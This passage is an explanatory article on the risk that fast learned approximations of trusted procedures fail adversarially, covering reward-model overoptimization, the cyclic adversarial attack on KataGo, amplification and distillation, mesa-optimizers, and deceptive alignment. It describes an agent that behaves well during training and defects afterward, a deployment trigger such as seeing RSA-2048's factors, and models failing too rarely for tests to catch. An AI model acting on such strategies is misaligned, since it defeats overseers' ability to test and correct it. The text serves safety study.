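# Treating Fast Learned Approximations of Trusted Procedures as Potentially Adversarial

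## What does it mean to replace a trusted procedure with a fast learned one?

Some procedures give answers that people rely on but are too slow or too large to run wherever someone needs an answer. A common remedy is to run the procedure in advance on many inputs, train a machine-learning model to reproduce its answers, and use the model in its place. The original computation or judgement is the trusted procedure, because people accept its answers as correct for the purpose at hand. The faster model is the approximation, and an input on which the two give different answers is a disagreement. Training makes disagreements rare on inputs like those in the training data, but it does not identify the inputs where they remain.

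Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, have asked whether engineers should treat a fast learned approximation as if it might be working against them. The case for doing so starts from how little anyone knows about the approximation's errors. Treating it this way can still look like a category mistake, because most approximations plainly have no aims.

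### Four examples

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, uses a precomputed table of scores to choose its advice. The table is too large for current avionics, so *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes a neural network to replace it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that wrong advice could turn an aircraft toward the one it is meant to avoid.

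A chess engine such as Stockfish is slow because it searches through many possible continuations before it scores a move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, had Stockfish score every legal move in the positions of 10 million human games, about 15 billion scores in all, and trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict them. The network scores each legal move without explicit search and plays the one with the highest score. It reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on the site Lichess, and it solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the version of Stockfish it imitated.

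Careful human judgement can also be the slow procedure. Chatbot developers want to know whether a thoughtful person would approve of each output in training, but no staff could read them all. So they collect judgements on a sample and train a reward model to predict the rest. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) counts this technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, among the most influential in AI safety.

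In the last example, the trusted procedure is a slow reference program that gives correct answers. A programmer asks a language model for a faster version and accepts it if it matches the reference on some test inputs. Developers do this with code for graphics processors, for example. The fast component is ordinary code, and the learned model's only role is to write it. A person can read that code, unlike a model's 270 million parameters, but a programmer who delegated the writing to save time may not read it.

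### What "trusted" covers

A procedure can be trusted only within limits. The ACAS scores, for example, are the best scores for the Markov decision process used to compute them, which is a mathematical model of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. How well the scores suit real encounters depends on how well that model describes how aircraft move.

In the chess work, the trusted procedure was itself weaker than another way of running the same engine. Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds for each legal move, and that version was rated 2711 in their tournament. Stockfish was rated 2935 when it spent about the same total time on a single search of the position. A perfect copy of the first version would therefore also have been 224 points weaker than the second.

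A network can copy its training labels faithfully and still be poorly suited to its task. When Stockfish found a forced checkmate, the researchers labeled the move as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves the mate would take. That label works for estimating who is winning, but it doesn't distinguish mate in three from mate in five, which matters for finishing the game. The network also has no record of its own earlier moves, so in won positions it sometimes drifted between winning plans and occasionally drew or lost.

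Disagreements can also be harmless. A small version of the network matched Stockfish's first choice in only about 63% of test positions but still solved about 83% of the puzzles, since many positions have several good moves. The number of disagreements is therefore a poor measure of harm unless we also know how much worse the network's move was in each case.

In the 2022 interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler, then at the research group Redwood Research, described to Filan two halves of the alignment problem, a division he credited to the researcher Paul Christiano. The first half is oversight, which is hard because for many tasks nobody can tell a good action from a bad one. Filan's example was a robot chief executive of Amazon, whose decisions the company could neither make nor confidently grade. This half has no trusted procedure yet. The second half,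 where the replacement problem mostly belongs, begins once a good training signal exists but takes too many people or model runs to use on every decision. Someone then has to train a system that gets things right without that signal, and a few of its errors might be impossible to repair.

### Four ways for errors to fall

Suppose an approximation makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1% of them wrong. 9,900 of the decisions are routine, and each error on these does 1 unit of harm. The other 100 are critical, and each error on these does 1,000 units. The total harm then depends almost entirely on what determines which decisions it gets wrong.

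| Case | Wrong decisions | Arithmetic | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 100 | 99 × 1 + 1 × 1,000 | 1,099 |
| Unknown bias | 100 | from 100 × 1 to 100 × 1,000 | 100 to 100,000 |
| Outside search | about 120 | 99 × 1 + 0.8 × 1,000 + 20 × 1,000 | 20,899 |
| Chosen errors | 100 | 100 × 1,000 | 100,000 |

When errors are random, every decision is equally likely to be wrong, however important it is. People tend to picture this when they hear "99% accurate".

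An unknown bias is a consistent pattern in the errors that the users have not identified. If the errors fall mostly on routine decisions, the users are better off than they would be with random errors. But if the critical decisions happen to be the unusual ones, and the approximation is weak on unusual inputs, they may be far worse off. They cannot tell which is the case from the 1% figure. The chess network had consistent errors of this sort. Its input included only the current position, so it could not detect that a game was heading for a draw by repetition. Its designers understood this fault and patched part of it. Biases that no one has found are more worrying, because designers cannot work on them.

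In the outside-search case, a person or a program looks for the errors. If 1% of critical inputs fail, someone who tries them at random finds a failure after 100 attempts on average and can then reuse it. The table assumes that this person controls 20 of the 100 critical decisions and submits the same failing input each time. The harm rises to about nineteen times that of random errors, while the observed error rate rises only from 1% to 1.2%. In chess, Ruoss and colleagues could not rule out that an opponent might similarly find a weakness in their network through repeated play, and they varied its opening moves partly to prevent this.

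In the chosen-errors case, the component determines when to err. It "chooses" in the sense that something in its computation picks out occasions when an error would serve some end, and produces errors there. This doesn't require an inner life. Such a component could make only 10 errors in 10,000 decisions and cause 10,000 units of harm if all ten were critical. Its error rate would be 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in the random case, but it would cause nine times as much harm.

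Ziegler described two ways a model could do this and still pass its tests. It could behave well until a change in its inputs indicated that testing had ended. Or it could fail at random, but so rarely that the tests would probably miss it. A model that fails once in 100,000 decisions has about a 90% chance of passing all of 10,000 tests, but would fail about 100 times over 10 million decisions in use. Ziegler used these hypothetical models to show what a good measurement would have to detect.

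### Guarantees, failures and stakes

Write *T* for the trusted procedure and *f* for the approximation. An average-case guarantee bounds how often they disagree over a stated distribution *D* of inputs:

Pr[*f*(*x*) ≠ *T*(*x*)] ≤ ε, for *x* drawn from *D*.

A worst-case guarantee holds for every allowed input, however it was chosen:

cost(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ *c*, for all allowed *x*.

The average-case bound limits the number of errors, but it usefully limits harm only if the errors occur without regard to how harmful they are. When an outsider supplies the inputs, they no longer come from *D*, so the bound doesn't apply to them. When the component chooses its errors, the bound can hold while the harm is as large as a 1% error rate allows. People want a worst-case guarantee because it covers all four cases, but it is much harder to get. It doesn't have to require agreement everywhere. For a collision-avoidance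 network, it might be enough that the network never advises a turn toward the other aircraft, and a network could satisfy that by a wide margin while differing from the table in thousands of small ways.

Alignment researchers also sort failures by their source. A failure is benign if the system does badly because it lacks the ability to handle an input, and malign if the system stays competent but works against its users. Random errors and unknown biases are benign, as are weaknesses that an outside attacker exploits, since the aim is the attacker's. Errors that the system chooses to make are malign. The distinction is less clear when one component optimizes against another. For example, a program that searches all possible plans for the one a reward model scores highest will tend to find plans that the reward model overrates. The reward model's mistakes are benign, but a competent search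 is selecting for them.

How much any of this matters depends on the stakes. In a low-stakes setting no single error does lasting harm, so only average performance over a long run counts. In a high-stakes setting one error can do lasting harm. Christiano's formal version of low stakes uses the most that any one decision can cost (ρ), the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can retrain on what went wrong (*k*), and the total number of decisions (*T*, here a number and no longer the procedure). The goal is a total loss, compared with a system that acts as intended throughout, that grows no faster than

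ρ · *k* · √*T*.

With ρ = 1 and *k* = 1, and ignoring constant factors, the total loss is about 100 units over 10,000 decisions (0.01 per decision) and about 1,000 units over a million (0.001 per decision). Errors keep happening, but retraining keeps correcting them, so the average loss shrinks. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this form for convex problems, in which every local optimum is a global one. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so applying the bound there is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

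The argument fails when ρ is very large, because the harm is done before retraining can help. It is also incomplete when ρ is small, because thousands of low-stakes decisions that all lean the same way could do a society great harm if nobody understood them well enough to correct the training signal.

### Amplification and distillation

The question entered AI alignment through a training scheme of Christiano's that repeatedly performs this replacement. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) set out to train models for tasks that no person can demonstrate or grade, such as designing a transit system. Their scheme alternates two steps.

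Amplification builds a slow procedure out of a person and a model. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, hands those to copies of the current model, and combines the answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes this as Amp(*M*), meaning a human answering a question with access to the model *M*. Distillation then trains a fast model, the student, to imitate the outputs of this slow procedure, the teacher. In the next round, the student replaces the copies, the person can answer somewhat harder questions, and the cycle repeats. If all goes well, the final model approximates what an enormous team of copies of the person would have answered.

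In one of the 2018 experiments, the task was to say where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is applied up to 63 times. A question about 2*k* shuffles can be split into two questions, where the item lands after *k* shuffles and where it lands from there after *k* more. A model that can handle 16 shuffles can therefore help produce training data for 32. Christiano and colleagues tried this scheme on five toy tasks, including this one, with a hand-coded algorithm in the human role. The scheme learned all five almost as fast as a model trained directly on the correct answers.

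The results also show that the student was always less accurate than the system it imitated. When that system answered questions one level harder, it was slightly less accurate than the student had been on the easier level, because each right answer now required several right sub-answers. To see roughly how these losses could add up, suppose each distillation loses 1% of accuracy, errors are independent, and any wrong sub-answer spoils the result. Accuracy at the top of the shuffling task's five levels would then be 0.99³¹, or about 73%. The researchers could see such losses in the experiments because they knew the right answers, but the scheme is meant for tasks where nobody knows them.

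Every round involved two approximations. To save effort, the researchers also trained a second model to predict how the human role would split questions and combine answers, and used its predictions to generate the training data. The student copies only the outputs, not the step-by-step decomposition. It will generally reach its answers by some other route, so people's confidence in the steps does not carry over to it.

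The hope for safety is that if the person is trustworthy and the copies are trustworthy helpers, then the combination is trustworthy too, and so is a student trained to imitate it. An average-case guarantee may not be enough for that last step, distillation. A flaw in the student in one round becomes part of the trusted procedure in the next. The combining step catches some flaws; in the toy tasks, it returned a question mark when sub-answers contradicted each other. But the copies are all the same model, so they share its biases, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. If training produced a mesa-optimizer, a model that itself searches for outputs that score well on some internal objective, its errors could be chosen rather than accidental.

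Later proposals add a defence at this link. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a variant in which the amplified system also inspects the student whenever the target of imitation changes. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, proposes building an estimator of how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then training the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator has to be adversarially robust, because training a model to lower the estimate also selects for models whose catastrophe rate it underestimates.

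## When do ordinary errors do as much harm as an attack?

Training a model to lower ARC's estimate of its catastrophe rate is something like attacking the estimator, although nobody wants the estimator to fail. The same problem arises whenever a search uses an approximation's scores to decide what to keep. Suppose engineers generate 1,000 designs for a bridge, score them with a fast learned model because the structural simulation takes too long, and build the design with the highest score. That design can come out on top because it is strong or because the model overrates it, and the score alone doesn't show which.

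### How selection finds errors

If 1,000 designs are equally good and the model's score for each is off by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, about two-thirds of the scores will be off by less than *s*. But the highest-scoring design is the one with the largest error in its favor. That error averages about 1.5*s* among 10 designs, 2.5*s* among 100 and 3.2*s* among 1,000. It keeps growing slowly with the number of designs *n*, and approaches *s*√(2 log *n*) when *n* is very large.

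Real designs also differ in quality. Let quality vary with the same standard deviation *s*, independently of the errors. The best of 1,000 designs then scores about 4.6*s* above average. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's lead, or 2.3*s*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal distributions. If quality and error both average zero,

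expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the errors had twice the standard deviation of quality, only a fifth of the winner's lead would be real.

In this model, selecting on a noisy score is still worth doing. The engineers get a bridge 2.3*s* better than average, compared with 3.2*s* if they had perfect scores, and scoring more designs always helps. The errors do harm only if the engineers believe the 4.6*s* and cut the safety margin to match.

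Errors can do much more harm when they have heavy tails, meaning the chance of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, suppose the model scores 99.9% of designs perfectly but gives each of the others an enormous bonus. Suppose also that the bonuses vary so widely in size that whenever any design gets a bonus, the design with the largest one wins. With 10 designs there is rarely a bonus, so the best design usually wins. With 10,000 there are almost always several, and the winner is no better on average than a design picked at random.

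| Designs scored | Score of winner, normal errors | Quality of winner, normal errors | Quality of winner, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

(All figures are averages, in units of *s* above the average design.)

The model in the last column has an excellent average-case guarantee, with an error rate of 0.1%. It is better than the model with normal errors for choosing among 100 designs, but worthless for choosing among 10,000.

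*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general results of this kind for errors that are independent of quality. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, raising the score a candidate must reach eventually brings the average quality of the accepted candidates back to where it started. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper bound, average quality keeps rising without limit.

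They also examined the penalty that developers usually apply for drifting from the original language model when they train a language model to score well on a reward model. Developers measure this drift by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is larger the more the two models' output probabilities differ. The penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The trained model can then raise its average score as high as you like, while its divergence stays close to zero, by very rarely producing an output that the reward model vastly overrates.

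Kwa and colleagues then checked two open reward models for heavy tails, using up to 30,000 strings of random text and 16,000 strings from a chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also ran an automated search for high-scoring strings. If a chat model had produced the best of these strings 1% of the time, its behavior would have moved far from the original, but its average score would have risen by only a few hundredths of a point.

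That is mildly reassuring about those two models. But the reassuring result for light tails also depends on errors being independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice. In the bridge example, the strongest designs may be unusual, and the learned model may be least reliable on unusual designs.

### Over-optimizing a reward model

Measuring this effect on real reward models would take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. They used this gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then held back a tenth of the comparisons and used the rest to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

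They then optimized against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that its answers get higher proxy scores.

With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-*n*, the gold score *R* followed a simple curve,

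*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β. At twice that distance the whole gain is gone, and the answers are no better than if nobody had optimized at all. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted an experiment that went up to *n* = 60,000.

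If the proxies' errors had been independent of quality and normally distributed, the gold score would have kept rising, as in the middle columns of the table above. It fell, so the errors must have had heavier tails, been related to quality, or both.

Larger proxies and more training data both helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A stronger optimizer did not make matters worse. When the researchers replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty gave no lasting protection, and in their setup it worked much like stopping training early.

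Some newer training methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's preferences, but they also over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score. Smaller models tended to rely more on simple features such as the length of an answer, and correcting for length did not stop the over-optimization.

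Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how much more data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one. They treated optimization as picking from a list of answers whose true qualities are normally distributed, with only a set of pairwise comparisons as a guide. In this model the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

σ√(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

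where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the prompt at hand. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If *K* is small, the model can't move far enough to use what the data reveal. If *K* is large, the data run out first, and further optimization can only exploit the proxy's mistakes.

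The data limit rises very slowly. With *p* = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 37%. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each proxy chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve that grows with √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores, while a straight line explained 57.1%. A curve in log *M* fit almost as well for that proxy but worse for the larger ones. The pattern also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

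This means that a developer has to multiply the number of comparisons to raise the safe value of *K* by a fixed amount, so data must grow much faster than optimization.

### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

A reward model's weaknesses may not seem surprising, because it is only moderately good at its job. Programs that play the board game Go, however, are far better than people. KataGo, the strongest open-source one, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network learns to predict which moves the search will favor and who will win, so it is a fast approximation of a slower procedure. KataGo still searches when it plays, and about 64 "visits" (the unit of search) per move are enough for superhuman play.

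*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network on any position, but had no access to its weights. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

An adversarial program can beat the Go program KataGo, even though it plays badly enough to lose to human amateurs. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring while KataGo misjudges the danger. The same "cyclic" attack works against several other Go programs, and human experts have learned to carry it out without a computer's help. KataGo's blunder is a benign failure, but KataGo loses game after game because the adversary can bring about the same kind of position every time.

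Beating KataGo by playing well is hard, even with a head start that the adversary does not need. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, lost one game to KataGo and then won two, as 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. In the second game, Shin planned to simplify the position and protect that lead.

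*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to repair the programs. KataGo's developer had already begun the simplest, starting a small share of training games from hand-made positions showing the cyclic attack. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. But after the researchers trained that adversary further against KataGo's December 2023 network, it won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, by FAR.AI, the research nonprofit behind much of this work, reports that it won 27% at 65,536 visits.

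Another adversary found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then limits its moves. This adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, after training with 6% as much computing power as KataGo. The developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

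For their second repair, they spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds, but the last adversary still won 42% of games when KataGo searched with 65,536 visits. A separate adversary that had never seen the intermediate versions won 81% at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended KataGo. More search reduced this adversary's win rate to 4% at 4,096 visits.

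For the third repair, Tseng and colleagues tested whether the type of network was at fault. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small local patches and so might struggle with a ring that spans the board. They trained a strong Go program around a transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly, but the program still lost 78% of games to a retrained cyclic adversary at 65,536 visits. They now suspect the training method, because a program that only plays itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistake.

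*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that mixing the two network types cut the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%, measured on 24 recorded games of the original adversary. The earlier repairs also did well against old attacks but failed against new ones, so this result is weak evidence of how the mixed network would do against a new adversary.

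KataGo has since gained transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says in its announcement *Transformers are here* that they misread complicated fights less often. There seems to be no published test of them against a newly trained adversary, so it is unclear whether KataGo is still vulnerable to cyclic attacks.

Repair may still be possible despite these results. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack took little computing power, and that generating attacks took 18 times as much as defending did in their arms race. Faster ways of finding attacks might let developers train against enough of them. But Go should have been an easy case, because the rules limit what an attacker can do and the program's whole purpose is to beat opponents.

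### Rewarding a system through its helper

Most approximations face no opponent built to find their mistakes, as the Go adversary was, and the pressure on them depends on how their developers use them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) develops this point. Many plans for making an AI system safe use a second learned model, a helper, to train or check the main one. If the helper has exploitable mistakes, the risk depends on whether the main system can exploit them and whether anything pushes it to.

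| Use of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies the reward in training | Medium | High | High |
| Supplies examples to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Is amplified and then imitated | High | Low | Medium |
| Audits the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings are FAR.AI's judgements, not measurements. FAR.AI reasons that a main system rewarded through the helper gains from anything that raises the helper's score, including outputs that the helper overrates. Training will tend to find such outputs whether or not the system has any concept of deception. People can correct the helper's mistakes as they notice them, but the main system may find new ones faster than people can correct them.

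A system that imitates the helper gains nothing from finding inputs on which the helper is wrong, because it only has to match a fixed set of examples. It usually fails by matching them too closely, which is fairly harmless. However, pure imitation of people can reach only about human level.

Amplification gets past that limit. In principle, the model is under pressure to avoid asking its copies questions that they would get badly wrong. But it is also well placed to trigger those mistakes, and one bad answer deep in a tree of questions could "infect" the answers built on it.

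An auditing tool puts little pressure on the main system as long as nobody trains against its verdicts. Researchers still apply some pressure if they stop a training run when the audit looks bad and try again with different settings, because they are selecting for runs that pass. A system with aims of its own might try to fool the audit even without such selection.

FAR.AI's argument is more convincing about the direction of the pressure than about how strong the pressure must be to do harm. In the reward-model experiments, moderate optimization through a flawed helper improved the true score, and the damage came only with further optimization. A "high" rating is therefore a reason to limit the optimization or check its results against the trusted procedure, but it doesn't show that every use of a learned reward will end badly.

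### Do small errors in an imitation compound?

FAR.AI rates amplification as only a medium risk, partly because it relies on imitation. Whether an imitation can be faithful enough was a central question in a 2018 public exchange between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Yudkowsky argued that a model trained on examples of what a trusted person would do mostly does the same but has "weird squiggles", small irregularities that show up on ordinary-looking inputs that the training data never covered. Adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail, expose irregularities of this kind. He did not expect any realistic amount of extra computing power to remove them. He also thought that a system doing difficult work would run into them without an attacker, because any plan that achieves something hard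 is unusual compared with a random plan.

Small losses add up along a chain of copies, as in the shuffling task. If each copy answers as the trusted person would with probability 0.999, a task that needs 1,000 right answers succeeds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

If the errors are independent, voting almost solves this. With three copies at each step and a majority vote, a step fails about three times in a million, and the task succeeds 99.7% of the time. But if all three get the same questions wrong, as copies of one model tend to, voting doesn't help and the task still succeeds only 37% of the time. The success rate could be even lower if the system chooses among many answers by how good they look, because it would then be selecting for its copies' mistakes.

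Christiano argued that developers would keep training the model on the inputs the working system produces, even as those inputs change, so it would not be trained only on normal inputs and then given strange ones. By his low-stakes argument, the total harm from the errors would then be limited.

He proposed a narrower goal than matching the trusted person exactly, which was for the model to keep a wide safety margin around actions that would cause irreversible harm. He hoped that many models could do this and still do their work. He also guessed that, with a large enough model and enough data, training against adversarial examples would eventually make image classifiers robust to small alterations.

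Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this answer. He was willing to treat the basic training algorithm as neutral, in that it has no purposes that could distort what it teaches. He did not think an irregular model would be neutral when helping to train the next one, since its irregularities could affect everything it produces. He also expected such a complicated scheme to need far more repair than a project in a race would have time for.

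Another participant challenged the idea of a safety margin. If the system's job is something like preventing a nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe is part of nearly every decision it makes, so developers can't treat it as a separate, easier task. Many small decisions that are wrong in the same way could add up to the disaster that the margin was meant to prevent.

Christiano's strongest general reply was that researchers can try the scheme on small systems long before a failure would be catastrophic. He compared this engineering work to writing an encryption library, which takes a lot of work to get right but can then give stronger protection just by using longer keys. He put the chance that alignment is that kind of problem at more than one in three, and thought Yudkowsky was more than 90% confident that it isn't.

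The later work on Go supports parts of both positions. As Yudkowsky expected, superhuman programs still had serious irregularities on positions that amateurs can handle, even after several rounds of training against them. But retraining fixed each attack with little effort once someone had found it, and losing a few games in the meantime did no lasting harm, as Christiano expected. Go is a poor test of his hope for a wide safety margin, because a program that has to win a close game can't stay far from every position that might lose.

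## Could the learned approximation have aims of its own?

The Go program KataGo loses to the cyclic attack because it misjudges a position, and losing serves no goal within the program. A component could choose its errors only if its computation served a goal its users don't share. Nobody would design a collision-avoidance network or a reward model to have such a goal, but the worry is that training could produce one that does.

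*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the standard case for worrying that a learned system could have aims of its own. The paper calls a system an "optimizer" only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer, because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. If the network it finds also runs a search when people use it, that network is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is Greek for "below").

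The term means that the network as a whole runs a search algorithm, not that a little agent is hidden somewhere inside it. Two models can give the same outputs even though only one of them searches, so nobody can tell from outputs alone whether a model is searching.

### Why training might favor a model that searches

A few simple rules are enough to play perfect tic-tac-toe, so training on it doesn't favor a model that searches. But almost every chess game reaches positions that nobody has seen before, and searching for a good move in the current position is a smaller task than finding rules during training that work in all positions.

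Hubinger and colleagues turned this into a toy model. Suppose a task has *N* kinds of situation, and each needs completely different behavior. Training can do *P* bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of candidates still under consideration. Building a search that can do *x* bits of its own in any situation uses up *f*(*x*) of those bits. Training spreads the rest over the *N* situations, so the total optimization behind each response is

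(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

Training then favors the *x* that makes this total largest. For example, let *P* = 10,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*².

| Kinds of situation (*N*) | Bits from training, per situation | Bits from the learned search (*x*) | Search's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 75 | 50 | 40% |
| 200 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

Training can prepare a response to each kind of situation if there are only a few, but building a general search is a better use of training when there are many. The exact figures depend on the choice of *f*, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable simplifications. The model relies most on the assumption that a search is no harder to build when the situations are more varied.

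They also argue that training tends to favor models with short descriptions, and that a search can be a short description of complicated behavior. The list of turns through one long maze takes more bits than a program that finds paths through any maze. A training process with a strong enough bias toward short descriptions might therefore produce the general program even if it used only one maze.

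Other pressures make a mesa-optimizer less likely. Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network by many small changes, so it may struggle to produce a search algorithm if a partly built one is useless. A limit on running time favors responses worked out during training. A model that stores a separate answer for every input can't be a mesa-optimizer, because it does no search.

The table of collision-avoidance scores is a model of that last kind, unlike the network that replaces it. A network that only has to advise on encounters between aircraft can probably do well with stored rules. A chess network looks more likely to learn to search. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like search to play well. Ruoss and colleagues later trained such a network to grandmaster level, but its strength alone doesn't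 show how it picks its moves.

People often reason about how to reach their goals, so a model that approximates human judgement may need to be able to reason that way too, and it could use that ability for other ends. *Risks from Learned Optimization* suggests that predicting a person's judgements might even require a similar process with motives of its own. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) applies the basic argument to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that only predicts the next word.

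### Why the objective need only fit the training data

Search is not dangerous in itself. A network that searches for the chess move Stockfish would score highest is doing what its developers want. But training rewards outputs regardless of the objective behind them, so it can reinforce any objective that leads to good outputs on the training data.

Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and all the doors are red. An agent that looks for doors and one that looks for red things will earn the same reward. If the doors in later mazes are blue, the second agent will skillfully find its way to other red objects. This differs from getting lost because the agent can still navigate the new mazes, but its objective doesn't match the developers'.

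Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect mismatches like this. Many objectives usually fit the training data, but only a few of them also match the intended one everywhere else. Some of the wrong ones will be simpler, and they may also be quicker to use. A child who cared only about passing on genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce the chance of having children twenty years later. Disliking pain takes much less thought. People evolved many such shortcuts, and they now follow some of them in ways that do nothing for reproduction, as when they have sex using contraception.

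More varied training data can rule out some wrong objectives. If a few of the training doors are blue, the agent that looks for red things loses reward. But ruling out every objective simpler than the intended one gets exponentially harder as the intended one gets more complex. If we measure simplicity by length in bits, there are about a thousand possible objectives shorter than 10 bits and about a million shorter than 20.

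### Why good behavior might not outlast training

In the maze, the mismatch shows up as soon as the doors change color. A mesa-optimizer that also has a model of its own training could hide a mismatch for longer. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and they illustrate it with an agent that runs five times. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over all five runs. If the agent goes to B on either of the first two runs, training will then replace this objective.

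If the agent goes to B at the first opportunity, training changes it, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and to B afterward, it reaches B three times. A search for the plan with the most visits to B will choose the second plan, so the agent will behave exactly as the developers want during training.

The agent doesn't need to know which run it is in. If it can't tell, its best strategy is to go to B at random, more than half the time. An agent that expected training to last much longer would have to gamble less often, or wait for a rare and especially good opportunity. Either behavior would be hard to catch because, like the failures of Ziegler's model, it would happen too rarely for tests to detect.

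Hubinger and colleagues set out three conditions for deceptive alignment:

1. The model's objective extends past the next change to its parameters. Otherwise it gains nothing by influencing that change.
2. The model represents the fact that training selects it for some objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
3. The model expects the threat of modification to end, because training will stop or because it can do something to stop it.

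A collision-avoidance network almost certainly fails the second condition, since its inputs describe only two aircraft. The chess network receives one position at a time and is trained to copy fixed labels. A large language model that grades answers or writes code is a more serious candidate, because it learns from text that describes how developers train and test such models.

A capable model might also notice differences between training and deployment that developers can't remove. For example, it could treat seeing the solution to a problem too hard to solve during training as a sign that training was over. One such problem is finding the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. Developers who didn't have the factors couldn't include them in a test.

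This argument is that deceptive alignment is possible, and its authors called it speculative. They thought no system in 2019 was a dangerous mesa-optimizer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats deceptive alignment as the most concerning risk, but defines it more narrowly, as deliberately disempowering people in pursuit of an unwanted long-term goal. Experiments on trained models provide evidence about how likely any of this is, but the theoretical debate has mostly been about which models training tends to produce.

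### Does selecting for speed remove the danger?

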